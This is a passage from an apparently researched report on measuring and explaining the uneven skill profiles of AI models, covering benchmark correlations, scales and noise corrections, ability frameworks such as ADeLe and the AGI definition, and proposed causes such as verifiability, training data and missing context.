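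When they put those benchmarks back and allowed four separate skills, the statistical model predicted held-out scores much better. The best AI models ranked above every group of people on scientific knowledge, but below human experts on abstract puzzles. These rankings are uncertain because only 6% of the table contains a score. In four of the ten runs, the best AI models ranked below even the average person on the puzzles.

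Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten AI models on Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve working out the missing item in a three-by-three grid. The models generally did better with text than with pictures. People did better with pictures, getting 81% right in an earlier study, compared with about 44% when the items were strings of symbols. The 44% figure comes from only nine people per version, but the difference is large.

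Across AI models, a score on one test predicts a score on another better than it does across people, so the common claim that skills go together in people but not in AI needs qualifying. A model's strong mathematics score lets us predict that it will read clocks better than a weaker model, but not that it will read them as well as a person with the same mathematics score.

### How much of the general factor is real?

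Newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two tests will correlate if the sample spans enough years. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, 0.68 for pairs in different categories and 0.79 for pairs in the same category. It warns that the range of release dates strongly affects these correlations. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

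Krakauer measured this effect and found that release date alone explains between 47% and 72% of the variation in scores on his five benchmarks. When he looked instead at how much better or worse each model did than expected for its date, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive. So release dates inflate the general factor considerably but don't create it. Ilić and Gignac's result supports this, because half of their models were submitted within about five months, which leaves little time for a trend. In their sample, a model's size correlated at 0.54 with its general ability.

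Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened since early 2024, as developers began to specialise. Its share of the variance on the five benchmarks was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among those from the following six months. Specialisation may well be increasing, but these figures are weak evidence for it because each rests on only seven models. With so few, randomly shuffled scores gave a first component of more than 58% one time in twenty. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and tests separate models less well when more of them approach the maximum. For the period after that, he had only four models, too few for any statistical test.

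His claim that gains in one ability come at the expense of another is weaker still. After subtracting the first component, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces nearly all of that negative average. The five weights in his first component are almost equal, so subtracting it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to about zero, and a positive remainder on one test requires a negative one on another. If five such remainders vary equally, their average correlation is −0.25, whether or not the abilities compete. The pattern among the pairs may still be meaningful, with competition mathematics correlating positively with graduate science, and school arithmetic with programming.

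Related models cause a different problem. Two models from one family share most of their training data and methods, so 77 models from 21 families provide much less independent evidence than 77 unrelated ones would. To address this, Ilić and Gignac cut their original 3,862 models to 591, mainly by removing near-copies. Their results barely changed between looser and stricter cuts, which is reassuring. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) instead accounts for families in its statistical model, which fit best with four skills rather than one.

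The choice of benchmarks is probably the most serious weakness, because no statistical correction can fix it. If every model fails a test completely, or every model passes it, the scores don't vary, so the test can't correlate with anything and drops out of the analysis. The remaining tasks are those on which models are currently improving at different speeds. Epoch AI says it prefers widely used benchmarks that models have not yet mastered, which is sensible for tracking progress but not for discovering what models can't do. Developers also train with well-known benchmarks in mind, so scores may rise together simply because companies work on all of them at once.

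Two explanations of the general factor remain, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep version, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In the contingent version, the abilities are separate, and developers pay for progress on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent version, since Anthropic's focus on agentic coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

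Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is whether scores on an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for also follow the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to this with Raven's matrices and two other tests from neuropsychology. Scores on these tests correlated positively with scores on standard benchmarks, as the deep version predicts. But they ran these tests on only ten models, and Raven's matrices are among the best-known intelligence tests, so some developers may have trained on similar puzzles.

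## How to measure unevenness

A general factor describes differences among models, so it can't show how much one model's skills vary. To measure that variation, a tester has to choose the abilities, the people to compare the model with and a scale for the scores, then summarise the spread and allow for chance. Reasonable testers can make different choices, which may make the same model look very uneven or hardly uneven.

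### From scores to a spread

Suppose a tester picks K abilities and gives a model and a group of people the same test of each. On ability k, the model gets a share pₖ of the questions right and the people get hₖ. The simplest human-relative score is the difference:

dₖ = pₖ − hₖ

How uneven a model looks can depend on which people it is compared with. Suppose a model scores 80% on a law exam and 80% on a test of everyday physics. If adults in general score 40% on law and 90% on physics, the model's human-relative scores are +40 and −10, which are 50 points apart. If it is compared with lawyers who score 85% and 90%, its human-relative scores are −5 and −10, which are only 5 points apart.

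Romero and Martínez-Plumed (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the whole world population as the comparison group. Each level on their scales corresponds to the share of people who would succeed at it, and that share shrinks by a constant factor, B, from one level to the next. With a B of 10, one person in ten could do a level-1 task and one in a hundred a level-2 task. Nobody has tested a sample of the whole world on all these abilities, so the researchers start from published human results, such as the PISA school tests, and use language models to extrapolate from one population to another. The scale therefore depends partly on a language model's estimates of human performance, which is a weakness when it is used to measure language models.

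A difference of ten points also means more on some tests than on others. Psychologists usually deal with this by dividing by the standard deviation of people's scores:

zₖ = (model's score − people's average) ÷ people's standard deviation

When scores are measured in human standard deviations, a model ten points below the human average gets −0.5 on a test where the standard deviation is 20 points and −5 on a test where it is two. On tasks that nearly everyone can do, the standard deviation is close to zero, so a small weakness produces a very large negative score. These are also the tasks on which people most often call models jagged.

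Once the scores share a scale, their standard deviation is a natural measure of unevenness. If d̄ is the average of the K human-relative scores, the spread is

S = √[Σ(dₖ − d̄)² ÷ (K − 1)].

Subtracting the average removes the model's overall level, so a model that scores 30 points below people on every ability counts as perfectly even. Some researchers instead report the range, which is the difference between the best and worst scores. The range is easier to understand, but it depends on only two abilities and tends to grow as testers add more abilities.

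### A gap that narrows and widens at once

Suppose people do equally well on two tests, so only the model's scores matter. An update raises the model's score from 50% to 75% on one test and from 90% to 97.5% on the other. The gap between its scores shrinks from 40 points to 22.5, so the model seems to have become more even.

The result reverses if the tester uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones:

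log-odds = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

| | Weaker skill | Stronger skill | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage, before | 50 | 90 | 40 |
| Percentage, after | 75 | 97.5 | 22.5 |
| Log-odds, before | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Log-odds, after | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.6 |

The gap in log-odds grows because errors fell by half on the weaker skill and by three-quarters on the stronger one.

Both calculations are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Percentages are the right scale for counting mistakes. On 100 tasks of each kind, the model used to make 40 more mistakes on the weaker skill and now makes about 22 more. Log-odds are better for measuring how far each skill has moved relative to the difficulty of the questions, because getting from 90% to 97.5% usually takes more improvement than getting from 50% to 75%.

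If the weaker score falls while the stronger one rises, the gap widens on every scale that keeps scores in the same order. But if both scores rise and the stronger one stays ahead, the gap narrows on some of these scales and widens on others. New models are usually better than old ones at nearly everything, so anyone who claims that AI is becoming more or less jagged usually needs to justify their choice of scale.

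### Subtracting the noise

Even a perfectly even model would get uneven scores, because each test contains a limited number of questions. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is

SE = √[p(1 − p) ÷ n]

for a test of n questions. With 100 questions and a true success rate of 50%, it is 5 percentage points.

Real differences and chance errors both add to the observed spread. Their squares add up, so the tester can subtract the noise:

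true spread ≈ √(S² − SE²)

Here SE² is the average squared standard error across the abilities. An observed spread of 10 points with a standard error of 5 leaves a spread of √(100 − 25), or about 8.7 points. With only 25 questions per ability, the standard error would be about 10 points, and the whole observed spread could be noise. If the tester has subtracted human scores, the squared standard errors of those scores have to be added to SE² too, because a small human sample can make a model look uneven.

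Noise affects log-odds differently. Their standard error is about 1 ÷ √[n p(1 − p)], so it grows as scores approach 100%. Suppose each of the four scores in the table above came from a separate set of 200 questions. The narrowing of 17.5 percentage points then has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The widening of 0.37 in log-odds has a standard error of about 0.55, so it could easily be due to chance.

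### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known skill profile. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper scores ten broad abilities, each worth ten points out of 100. It bases them on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results.

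| | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tasks range from solving calculus problems to remembering what the user said the day before. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. For retrieval, they got four of the six points for quickly producing ideas and names, but none of the four points for accuracy, because they frequently made things up.

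GPT-5 is far more capable than GPT-4 and also somewhat more uneven. If each of the ten abilities is rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the standard deviation across them is 28 points for GPT-4 and 33 for GPT-5. The increase depends entirely on including memory storage, the only ability on which both models scored zero. Most of the other abilities improved, and without memory storage the standard deviation is 28 for both models.

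A serious objection to any single measure is that whoever chooses the abilities partly determines the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) traces the ten abilities to a list of 16 human ones, from which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch. If GPT-5 scored zero on all six, its total would fall to 36% and the standard deviation of its scores would rise to 38. Leaving them out is reasonable because the aim was to measure the mind, but a company that makes robots might well want to include them.

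Weights raise the same difficulty. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that an AI with 90% on speed and 0% on memory storage would earn nine points for its speed, even though it couldn't retain anything new between sessions. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They call equal weighting one of many possible choices and recommend publishing the profile along with the total, because a high total could hide a crippling weakness.

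*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes the total itself sensitive to weaknesses. Instead of one plain average, it uses a range of exponents p. With a power mean of scores sₖ between 0 and 1, the total is

Mₚ = [(1 ÷ K) Σ sₖᵖ]^(1/p).

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and lowering p gives weak abilities more influence. At p = 0.5, the scores in the table give GPT-4 15% and GPT-5 49%. As p approaches zero, both totals fall to zero, because each model has at least one score of zero. No single value of p is right for all work, because how much a strength should make up for a weakness depends on the work.

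This profile also has ceilings. A model can't get more than ten points for mathematics, so GPT-5, which gets all ten, would tie with a model that solves open research problems. The spread therefore doesn't include any strength beyond the level of a well-educated adult.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe 100% as the score of a highly proficient person who has mastered every area on the list. Most graduates would presumably fall short in some areas, so their profiles would be uneven too. Until someone scores real people in the same way, it isn't clear how unusual a standard deviation of 33 is.

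### Abilities as levels of difficulty

An average score also depends on how hard the questions are. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of research it did with several universities, reports that the same model can score above 90% on easier tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on harder ones. A profile built from such averages might reflect differences in the difficulty of the tests rather than in the model's skills.

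Item response models estimate an AI system's ability separately from the difficulty of the questions. Psychologists developed them for exams in which different people answer different questions. The simplest ones use the same S-shaped curve as the Epoch Capabilities Index but apply it to single questions, so a system has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

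Epoch AI estimates difficulty from the scores of AI models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rate each question before looking at any model's answers. Their method, ADeLe, has 18 scales covering kinds of knowledge, abilities such as logical reasoning, and features such as how unusual a question is. A written guide describes each level of a scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above.

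The researchers used GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, because rating them all by hand would have taken too long. On a sample, its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with levels that five people had agreed on, which is good for a judgement of this kind.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions that place no higher demand on any other scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, this left 3,785 questions and gave an ability of 4.3. The model got 62% of those questions right. If the test had contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, that score would have fallen below 40%, but the ability would still have been 4.3, because the method calculates a separate success rate for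 each level.

The 15 models' profiles differed in shape. Larger models scored higher on knowledge. Models trained to reason step by step did better at logic, quantitative problems and picking out relevant information. They also did better at inferring what people believe or intend, though only about 300 questions tested this.

The method is weakest at the top of the scale because the benchmarks contained too few very hard questions. The best models' success rates had not always fallen to 50% by level 5. To complete the curves, the researchers assumed a success rate of zero at level 20 and gave that assumption half the total weight in the fit. Ability estimates well above 5 therefore depend partly on this assumption, and the true differences among a strong model's best skills could be larger or smaller than estimated.

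### Eight abilities with uncertainty

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, technical report, August 2026) builds on ADeLe and adds estimates of uncertainty. The researchers began with 18 abilities suited to office and manual work. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rated how much of each ability every question required. The researchers dropped two abilities on which the ratings hardly agreed, then merged the other 16 into eight groups because hard questions tended to require several abilities together. The final test had 19,535 questions.

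A question that needs several abilities raises a problem that the simple formula doesn't cover, which is whether a strength can make up for a weakness. Prunty and colleagues first calculate a margin for each ability that the question requires:

mₖ = cₖ − Dₖ

Here cₖ is the system's ability, on a logarithmic scale, and Dₖ is the level that the question requires. They then combine the margins in a way that gives the weakest one extra influence:

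z = α − ln[(1 ÷ K) Σ e^(−mₖ)]

In this formula, K counts only the abilities the question requires, and α is a constant shared by all systems. The chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose a question needs language at level 2 and planning at level 3, and a system has abilities of 4 in language and 2 in planning. Its margins are +2 and −1. With α at zero, averaging the margins would give a 62% chance of success, and counting only the lower margin would give 27%. The researchers' formula gives 41%.

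They used the formula in reverse to estimate the abilities of six Google and OpenAI systems from which questions each got right. The table shows the averages for five of the eight abilities. The uncertainty is the typical standard deviation of an estimate for one system.

| | Estimated ability | Uncertainty | Accuracy on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of facts | 5.59 | 0.37 | 59% |
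| Social understanding | 4.08 | 0.42 | 65% |
| Language | 4.02 | 0.38 | 59% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 0.19 | 57% |
| Keeping track of unseen objects | 0.29 | 0.15 | 46% |

All six systems were strong on facts, language and social understanding, and weak on planning and on reasoning about objects. Results varied much more between abilities than between systems. The main exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best system reached 2.37.

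Random variation in the systems' answers can't explain differences this large, but the difficulty scale might. Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one ability is as demanding as level 4 on another. If their guide rated every question about unseen objects one level too low, all six systems would seem one level worse at them than they are, and the six profiles would still look alike. The finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro plans better than the others is more reliable because it compares systems on a single ability.

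The highest estimate, an average ability of 5.59 for facts, is also partly an extrapolation, because no question required facts at level 5. The systems' estimated abilities for facts and unseen objects differ by more than five levels, but their accuracy on the two kinds of question differs by only 13 percentage points. Most of the estimated gap comes from how the formula attributes wrong answers to individual abilities when a question needs several.

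To check the calculation, the researchers simulated 20 systems with known abilities. The recovered profiles correlated at 0.92 with the true ones. This shows that the calculation works if real systems combine abilities as the formula assumes, but the simulation can't show whether they do.

Prunty and colleagues have good evidence that these six systems resemble one another. They haven't yet profiled people with the same questions, so they don't have good evidence that the shared profile is uneven by human standards.

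### Repeated runs and reworded prompts

A skill profile averages over many questions, so it doesn't show local unreliability. A model that scores 80% on geography might always fail the same fifth of the questions, or it might fail each question a fifth of the time. A tester has to repeat the questions, both word for word and rephrased, to tell these cases apart.

Let p_w be the model's success rate on one question with wording w, and p̄ the average over all the wordings. The total variation in its answers splits exactly into two parts:

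p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_w(1 − p_w) + variance of p_w

The first part comes from rerunning the same wording, and the second from changing it. Each p_w is estimated from a limited number of runs, so some of the apparent variance between wordings is noise, which the tester should subtract as before.

Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers to the car-wash riddle show why both parts matter. It succeeded 100% of the time with the short prompt and, at best, 30% of the time with the long commercial one. Using the 30% figure, the average is 65% and the total variation is 0.2275, of which 0.105 comes from rerunning and 0.1225 from changing the prompt. Someone who only repeated the short prompt would have found no unreliability.

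Opper's car-wash test is a published protocol for repeated runs, in which each model answers the same question ten times. Only 15 of the 53 models gave a mix of right and wrong answers, and those 15 were right in 56 of their 150 runs. Even if they varied as much as that total allows, differences between runs of the same model would account for only about 40% of the variation among the 530 answers. The rest comes from stable differences between models. Opper never reworded the question, so its results can't be used to estimate how much answers vary with wording.

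Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones, mainly to catch models trained on the test. The new version has to be as hard for people as the original, or the tester will mistake a change in difficulty for unreliability. The simplest way to check this is to have people answer every version too.

### Bursts of scientific ideas

In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (May 2026), Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues looked for unevenness in work that has no single right answer. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory wrote 155 open-ended prompts, such as a request to propose an experiment that could detect a new fundamental force. They asked each of 30 variants of 19 models for one idea after another until it repeated itself or stopped making sense, and scored it by the number of ideas it produced before then. Software measured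 how close each idea was in meaning to the earlier ones, and OpenAI's o1-mini judged novelty and coherence.

Scores on this test correlated at 0.76 with scores on a similar test of general creativity. Models that did well on one usually did well on the other, as we would expect if there were a general factor, but the rankings differed. Anthropic's models did relatively better on science and OpenAI's on general questions, a pattern that is hard to explain by chance because it groups by company.

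The study also found that better models were more uneven from one question to the next. The weakest models produced only a few ideas on every question, while the strongest produced very few on some and a great many on others. Mathur and colleagues call these "bursts" of creativity.

But counts naturally vary more when they are larger. If a model doubles its number of ideas everywhere, going from a range of 2–10 to 4–20, the range becomes twice as wide, but its unevenness on a logarithmic scale doesn't change.

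Chance alone could also produce bursts. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of failing at each new idea, whatever the question. It would average nine ideas before failing, but over 155 questions its counts would typically run from zero to about 50. With a 3% chance of failing, it would average 32 ideas, and its counts would run from zero to about 180. Each model is equally good at every question, yet the stronger one's counts have a much wider range and a long tail of apparent bursts.

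Comparisons between fields of science have the same problem, because the study's 155 questions leave only about 26 for each of its six fields. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on the physics of solids and liquids and worse on nanoscience. The difference may be real, but with so few questions per field, a handful of lucky runs could also produce it. Asking each question several times would show whether the bursts recur on the same questions.

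### What a human test measures in a model

Even a precise score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Prunty and colleagues point out that psychological tests are short and well known, so models have probably seen them, or very similar ones, in training. A model might pass a test of understanding other people's beliefs by matching it to familiar examples, then fail in a new situation.

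Some human abilities may not be useful categories for AI. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI systems and leave both out of ADeLe. Those two abilities make up a fifth of the AGI score.

One way to settle such disputes is to see which scales predict success on new tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether a model would answer it correctly. They scored the program by how often it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. It averaged 0.84 on kinds of tasks it had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Two predictors that used the question's text instead did worse on new tasks and benchmarks. This is good evidence that the ratings capture some of what makes questions hard for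 AI, but only indirect evidence for the ability profiles, which the program was not trained on.

Prompts and tools also change what a score means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that Hendrycks and colleagues' definition doesn't state whether performance that depends on prompting is enough. Hendrycks and colleagues do argue that a model can create an illusion of generality by using a strength to cover for a weakness, as when it rereads a very long conversation because it can't store memories, or searches the web because it can't reliably recall facts. They call these workarounds "capability contortions".

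An employer would usually care about the whole system, including any tools the model uses. Prunty and colleagues tested models without tools, and they note that a program that tracks what is happening in the background could keep a record of unseen objects. If GPT-5 got seven of the ten points for memory storage by using a note-taking tool, the standard deviation of its scores would fall from 33 to 26. Both figures would be correct, the first for the model alone and the second for the model with its tool.

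### What a report of unevenness should state

Anyone who claims that a system is uneven, or has become more so, should give readers enough detail to check whether the claim depends on a choice they would have made differently:

- The list of abilities, with the reason for choosing them, and the result after leaving out each one in turn. For GPT-4 and GPT-5, leaving out one ability removed the whole difference.
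- The people behind the comparison and their actual scores, including how much they vary.
- The scale. If the conclusion reverses between percentages and log-odds, the report should give both results and explain which one suits the question.
- The number of questions per ability and the spread that remains after subtracting noise.
- Any ability on which the system or the people scored close to 0% or 100%, because the true difference there could be much larger than the measured one.
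- The exact version of the model, the prompt, the tools and the time allowed for reasoning.
- The results of repeated runs and reworded prompts, separately from the profile.

A careful report on the model whose scores rose to 75% and 97.5% would state that the gap between them narrowed from 40 to 22.5 percentage points. It would also state that each test had 200 questions, which is too few to tell whether the gap in log-odds changed.

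## Explanations of why skills are uneven

A skill profile shows which of a model's abilities are weak, but not why. People who build and study AI models have offered several explanations, and each accounts for some failures well and others badly.

### Skills that a computer can check

In *Verifiability*, a short essay from November 2025, Karpathy argues that AI progresses fastest on tasks whose results a computer can check. He writes that in the 1980s, the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether it consisted of following a fixed procedure, as typing and bookkeeping did. Today, he says, a better predictor is whether a model can practise the task. The model must be able to make a great many attempts, starting again after each, and an automatic process must reward each one.

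Mathematics and programming meet all these conditions. For creative and strategic work, and for tasks that mix common sense with knowledge of a particular situation, developers have to rely on imitation or hope for transfer, where training on some tasks improves performance on others.

If Karpathy is right, a model should be uneven even within one job, because a computer can check some parts of the job and not others. Programming seems to fit this pattern, since tests can show whether code works but not whether it is well organised. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), a record of a talk he gave in April, describes AI-written code that works but is bloated and full of copied passages. Karpathy also tried repeatedly to get models to simplify microGPT, his deliberately minimal program for training a language model, and they couldn't. These are one programmer's impressions, but they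 fit his explanation.

Clock reading doesn't fit the explanation that models are better at tasks with checkable answers. A short program could draw a million clock faces and label each with the correct time, so a developer could give a model unlimited practice. Yet even the best model in Stanford's survey read clocks badly. The car-wash question doesn't fit either, because its answer can also be checked.

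By the April talk, Karpathy had changed his explanation to say that models do best at tasks that are "verifiable" and that "labs care" about. Labs build practice environments for skills that customers will pay for, and leave out many others that they could check just as easily. He gives chess as an example of how a lab's choices can affect a model's skills. GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and he believes this was mainly because someone at OpenAI added a large amount of chess data to the pre-training material, though some people took the improvement as a sign of general progress.

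An AI model wrote the summary of the talk, and Karpathy read it before posting it. It includes what it calls a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The formula works better as a list of influences. Multiplying the factors implies that a skill can't be strong if any of them is close to zero, but models write good essays, which are hard to check automatically. The formula also seems to count money twice. Karpathy (2026) explains in his post about the talk that revenue matters because it determines what laboratories put into training, which is already the "attention" factor. He adds that he is "still not 100% satisfied" with the explanation.

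A more serious problem is that outsiders can rarely observe what a laboratory is focusing on. If a model reads clocks badly, we can say that its developer didn't care about clocks, and if the next model reads them well, we can say that the developer started to care. The explanation fits either result, so it can't predict which one will occur. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the total adjustment during training goes towards each capability, then testing whether the early shares predict later unevenness better than the model's size does. The paper is theoretical and leaves those measurements for later work.

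Karpathy's explanation would be much less plausible if a skill stayed weak after a laboratory had demonstrably trained it hard with automatic checks, or if a judgement task improved as fast as mathematics without any training of its own. The second finding might be hard to recognise, because Karpathy also says that almost everything can be made checkable to some extent, for example by having a panel of language models judge writing. Checkability then depends on how much a check costs and how far people can trust it.

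### Work that developers can't reproduce in training

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) begins with how the company Figure taught a robot to walk in a computer simulation, which produced years' worth of practice in a few hours. The real robot could then walk without any adjustment. The same approach works badly for hammering a nail. Unlike the floor, a hammer moves as the robot uses it, and if the simulation gets the forces slightly wrong, the robot may learn a technique that works only in the simulation. Roboticists call this problem the sim-to-real gap.

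Lee argues that programming and mathematics have almost no gap between training exercises and real work. The programming language Python has exact rules for what any program does, so a training exercise behaves just like real code. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, does much the same for mathematics. But nearly every other office job involves dealing with people, whom nobody knows how to simulate well. Lee therefore doubts the common expectation that AI will massively disrupt other professions by 2027 or 2028.

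Karpathy's conditions already rule out much of this work. A computer can easily check whether a customer bought something, but a model can't try a million sales pitches on the same customer. Lee adds the condition that a simulation must be accurate, because a model can practise endlessly in an inaccurate one, collect automatic rewards and still learn the wrong thing.

One of Karpathy's own examples shows how this can happen even in programming. An AI agent was writing the payment system for his app MenuGen, which turns a restaurant menu into pictures of the dishes. The agent matched each payment to a user by email address. Such code runs without errors and would pass any test in which each invented customer has only one address. But people's habits are less exact than the rules of a programming language. Real customers may log in with one address and pay with another, and they would then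 not get what they had paid for.

Lee's explanation would be wrong if a model trained on simulated customers or colleagues did just as well with real ones. It also accounts poorly for the same cases as Karpathy's.

| Task | Can a program check the result? | Can developers reproduce the task? | How AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Mostly | Mostly | Very well |
| Selling | Yes | No | Not close to transforming the job, in Lee's view |
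| Reading a clock | Yes | Yes | Badly |
| Writing an essay | Not reliably | Not the readers | Well |

The first two rows support Lee, but the last two need another explanation.

### What models read, and in what form

One explanation is the amount of training data available for each task. In Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that AI writes essays well because developers built language models from huge collections of human writing. The Indian Express points out that the internet contains comparatively little about the physical world. Some of the missing knowledge may never appear in text. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Shape of Artificial Intelligence* observes that people learn to ride a bicycle by riding one, and that a written guide is no substitute.

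This explanation predicts that a model will do worse on a rare version of a task than on a common one. GPT-4 did so on the shift ciphers that McCoy and colleagues tested. Models' tendency to read clocks as ten past ten may have the same cause.

The form in which a model receives its input can also hide information. Software cuts text into chunks called tokens, which are often whole words or parts of words, and gives a language model a number for each chunk instead of its letters. The word "strawberry" might reach the model as one number for "straw" and another for "berry", and neither number shows how many r's the chunk contains. jdinkla, in *jagged frontier*, compares asking a model to count the r's to asking a fluent reader to count the pixels in a word they recognise at a glance.

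That comparison slightly overstates the problem. Some training text spells words out, so a model can learn which letters are in each chunk, but it has to recall those letters because it can't see them. Karpathy says developers have now patched the strawberry question.

A simple test is to put a space between the letters, so that the software will usually give each letter its own number. If a model counts no better with the spaces, chunking wasn't the problem. Chunking has nothing to do with the car wash example, and it can't alone explain GPT-4's trouble with the rarer ciphers, because shifts of 12 and 13 both turn ordinary words into gibberish that the software has to cut into odd pieces.

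### Missing context and memory

A model may also fail because it lacks information that any employee would have. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's research centre CSET asks how much of a job's context someone could paste into a model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. A programming project is close to ideal because it is already text. Her colleague's job managing CSET's finances is at the other extreme. The colleague works with several awkward university websites and guidance documents that are partly out of date, and she has to know whom to ask for an exception. Much of what she knows isn't written down.

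People can learn on the job, so they don't have to rehearse every program they might ever use. Today's models mostly can't do this. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick calls the lack of permanent learning a major source of jaggedness. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025) describes how laboratories make up for it by teaching skills in advance, with a supply chain of companies building environments in which models practise using a web browser or making financial models in Excel.

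This may be why laboratories' choices matter so much in Karpathy's explanation. If a model can't learn a job by doing it, its developer has to think of the job beforehand, so the model will tend to be good at the jobs its developer anticipated. It would depend much less on the developer's foresight if it kept learning while it worked.

Missing context is the easiest of these causes to test, because someone can supply the missing documents and try again. Missing context can't explain GPT-4's failure on the brand case in the consulting experiment, since the model had all the documents.

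### A game whose every step is known

All these explanations are hard to test on commercial models because outsiders don't know what went into the training or which intermediate steps a model takes. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) avoided this problem by training very small networks on an invented game.

In each round, the network sees a board with five slots and four weights of 2 to 9 units, each placed in one of the slots. The first step is to add up the weights in each slot, but only slot 1's total affects what happens next. The board is low if that total is 12 or less, high if it is 24 or more, and neutral otherwise. A hidden switch starts in the off position. A high board turns it on, a low board turns it off, and a neutral board leaves it unchanged. The network has to give the probabilities for the next board, which depend on the switch.

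| Switch | Next board low | Next board neutral | Next board high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| On | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A good forecast therefore needs both the slot-1 total and some memory of earlier boards. Tsiokos trained networks only on the forecasts, without giving them any totals.

Their average error was at most 0.0003 bits on a standard measure for which his pass mark was 0.01. But he constructed sequences of boards to look for failures, and on the worst of these each network misplaced about 25 percentage points of probability. Moving 25 points from "low" to "high" turns the first row of the table into the second, so these forecasts were about as bad as having the switch in the wrong position. A forecaster that knew the current board but none of the earlier ones would have been off by at most 19 points on the same sequences.

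Tsiokos then looked at how much of the adding the networks had learned. He trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to work out each slot's total from the numbers inside the network. For slot 1, the probe's accuracy rose from 26–37% before training to 97–98% afterwards. For the other slots, which the forecast doesn't need, it fell from 24–37% to 5–10%. In another game that needed all five totals, a probe read each one correctly at least 88% of the time. So the networks seem to have made totals easy to read when the final task needed them. Some information about the unused totals remained, since a more flexible probe still got them right about 38% of the time.

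The forecast didn't always use the slot-1 total correctly, even though the total could be read. Tsiokos tested a later set of networks on all 24,435 possible boards and counted those that a network treated as the wrong category. Of 473 such misreads across three networks, 433 had a slot-1 total within one unit of a boundary, such as 12 or 13, though fewer than 4% of all boards are that close. He then changed one feature of the training or the network at a time.

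| Change | Misread boards before, in three networks | After |
|---|---|---|
| Train on the true probabilities instead of one random outcome | 58, 328, 87 | 2, 1, 149 |
| Feed the network's own totals into its forecast | 331, 725, 637 | 117, 43, 39 |
| Supply exact totals with a separate input for each value, instead of as a number | 317, 121, 10 | 0, 0, 2 |

The networks in the second row had also learned to report the totals, but at first they couldn't use those reports in their forecasts. Teaching the totals without that connection seems to have done harm. Such networks misread between 473 and 815 boards, while networks in the same study trained only to forecast misread between 58 and 328. The third row illustrates the input-format problem, because only the form of the information changes.

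Later training could also destroy a skill. Tsiokos took a network that correctly added all 1,555 possible sequences of weights in a slot and trained it further on forecasts alone. After one adjustment, it got only 393, 5 and 518 of them right in three runs. After one adjustment a tenth of the normal size, it got at least 1,468 right. When he stopped the forecast training from changing the part of the network that did the adding, it still got all 1,555 right.

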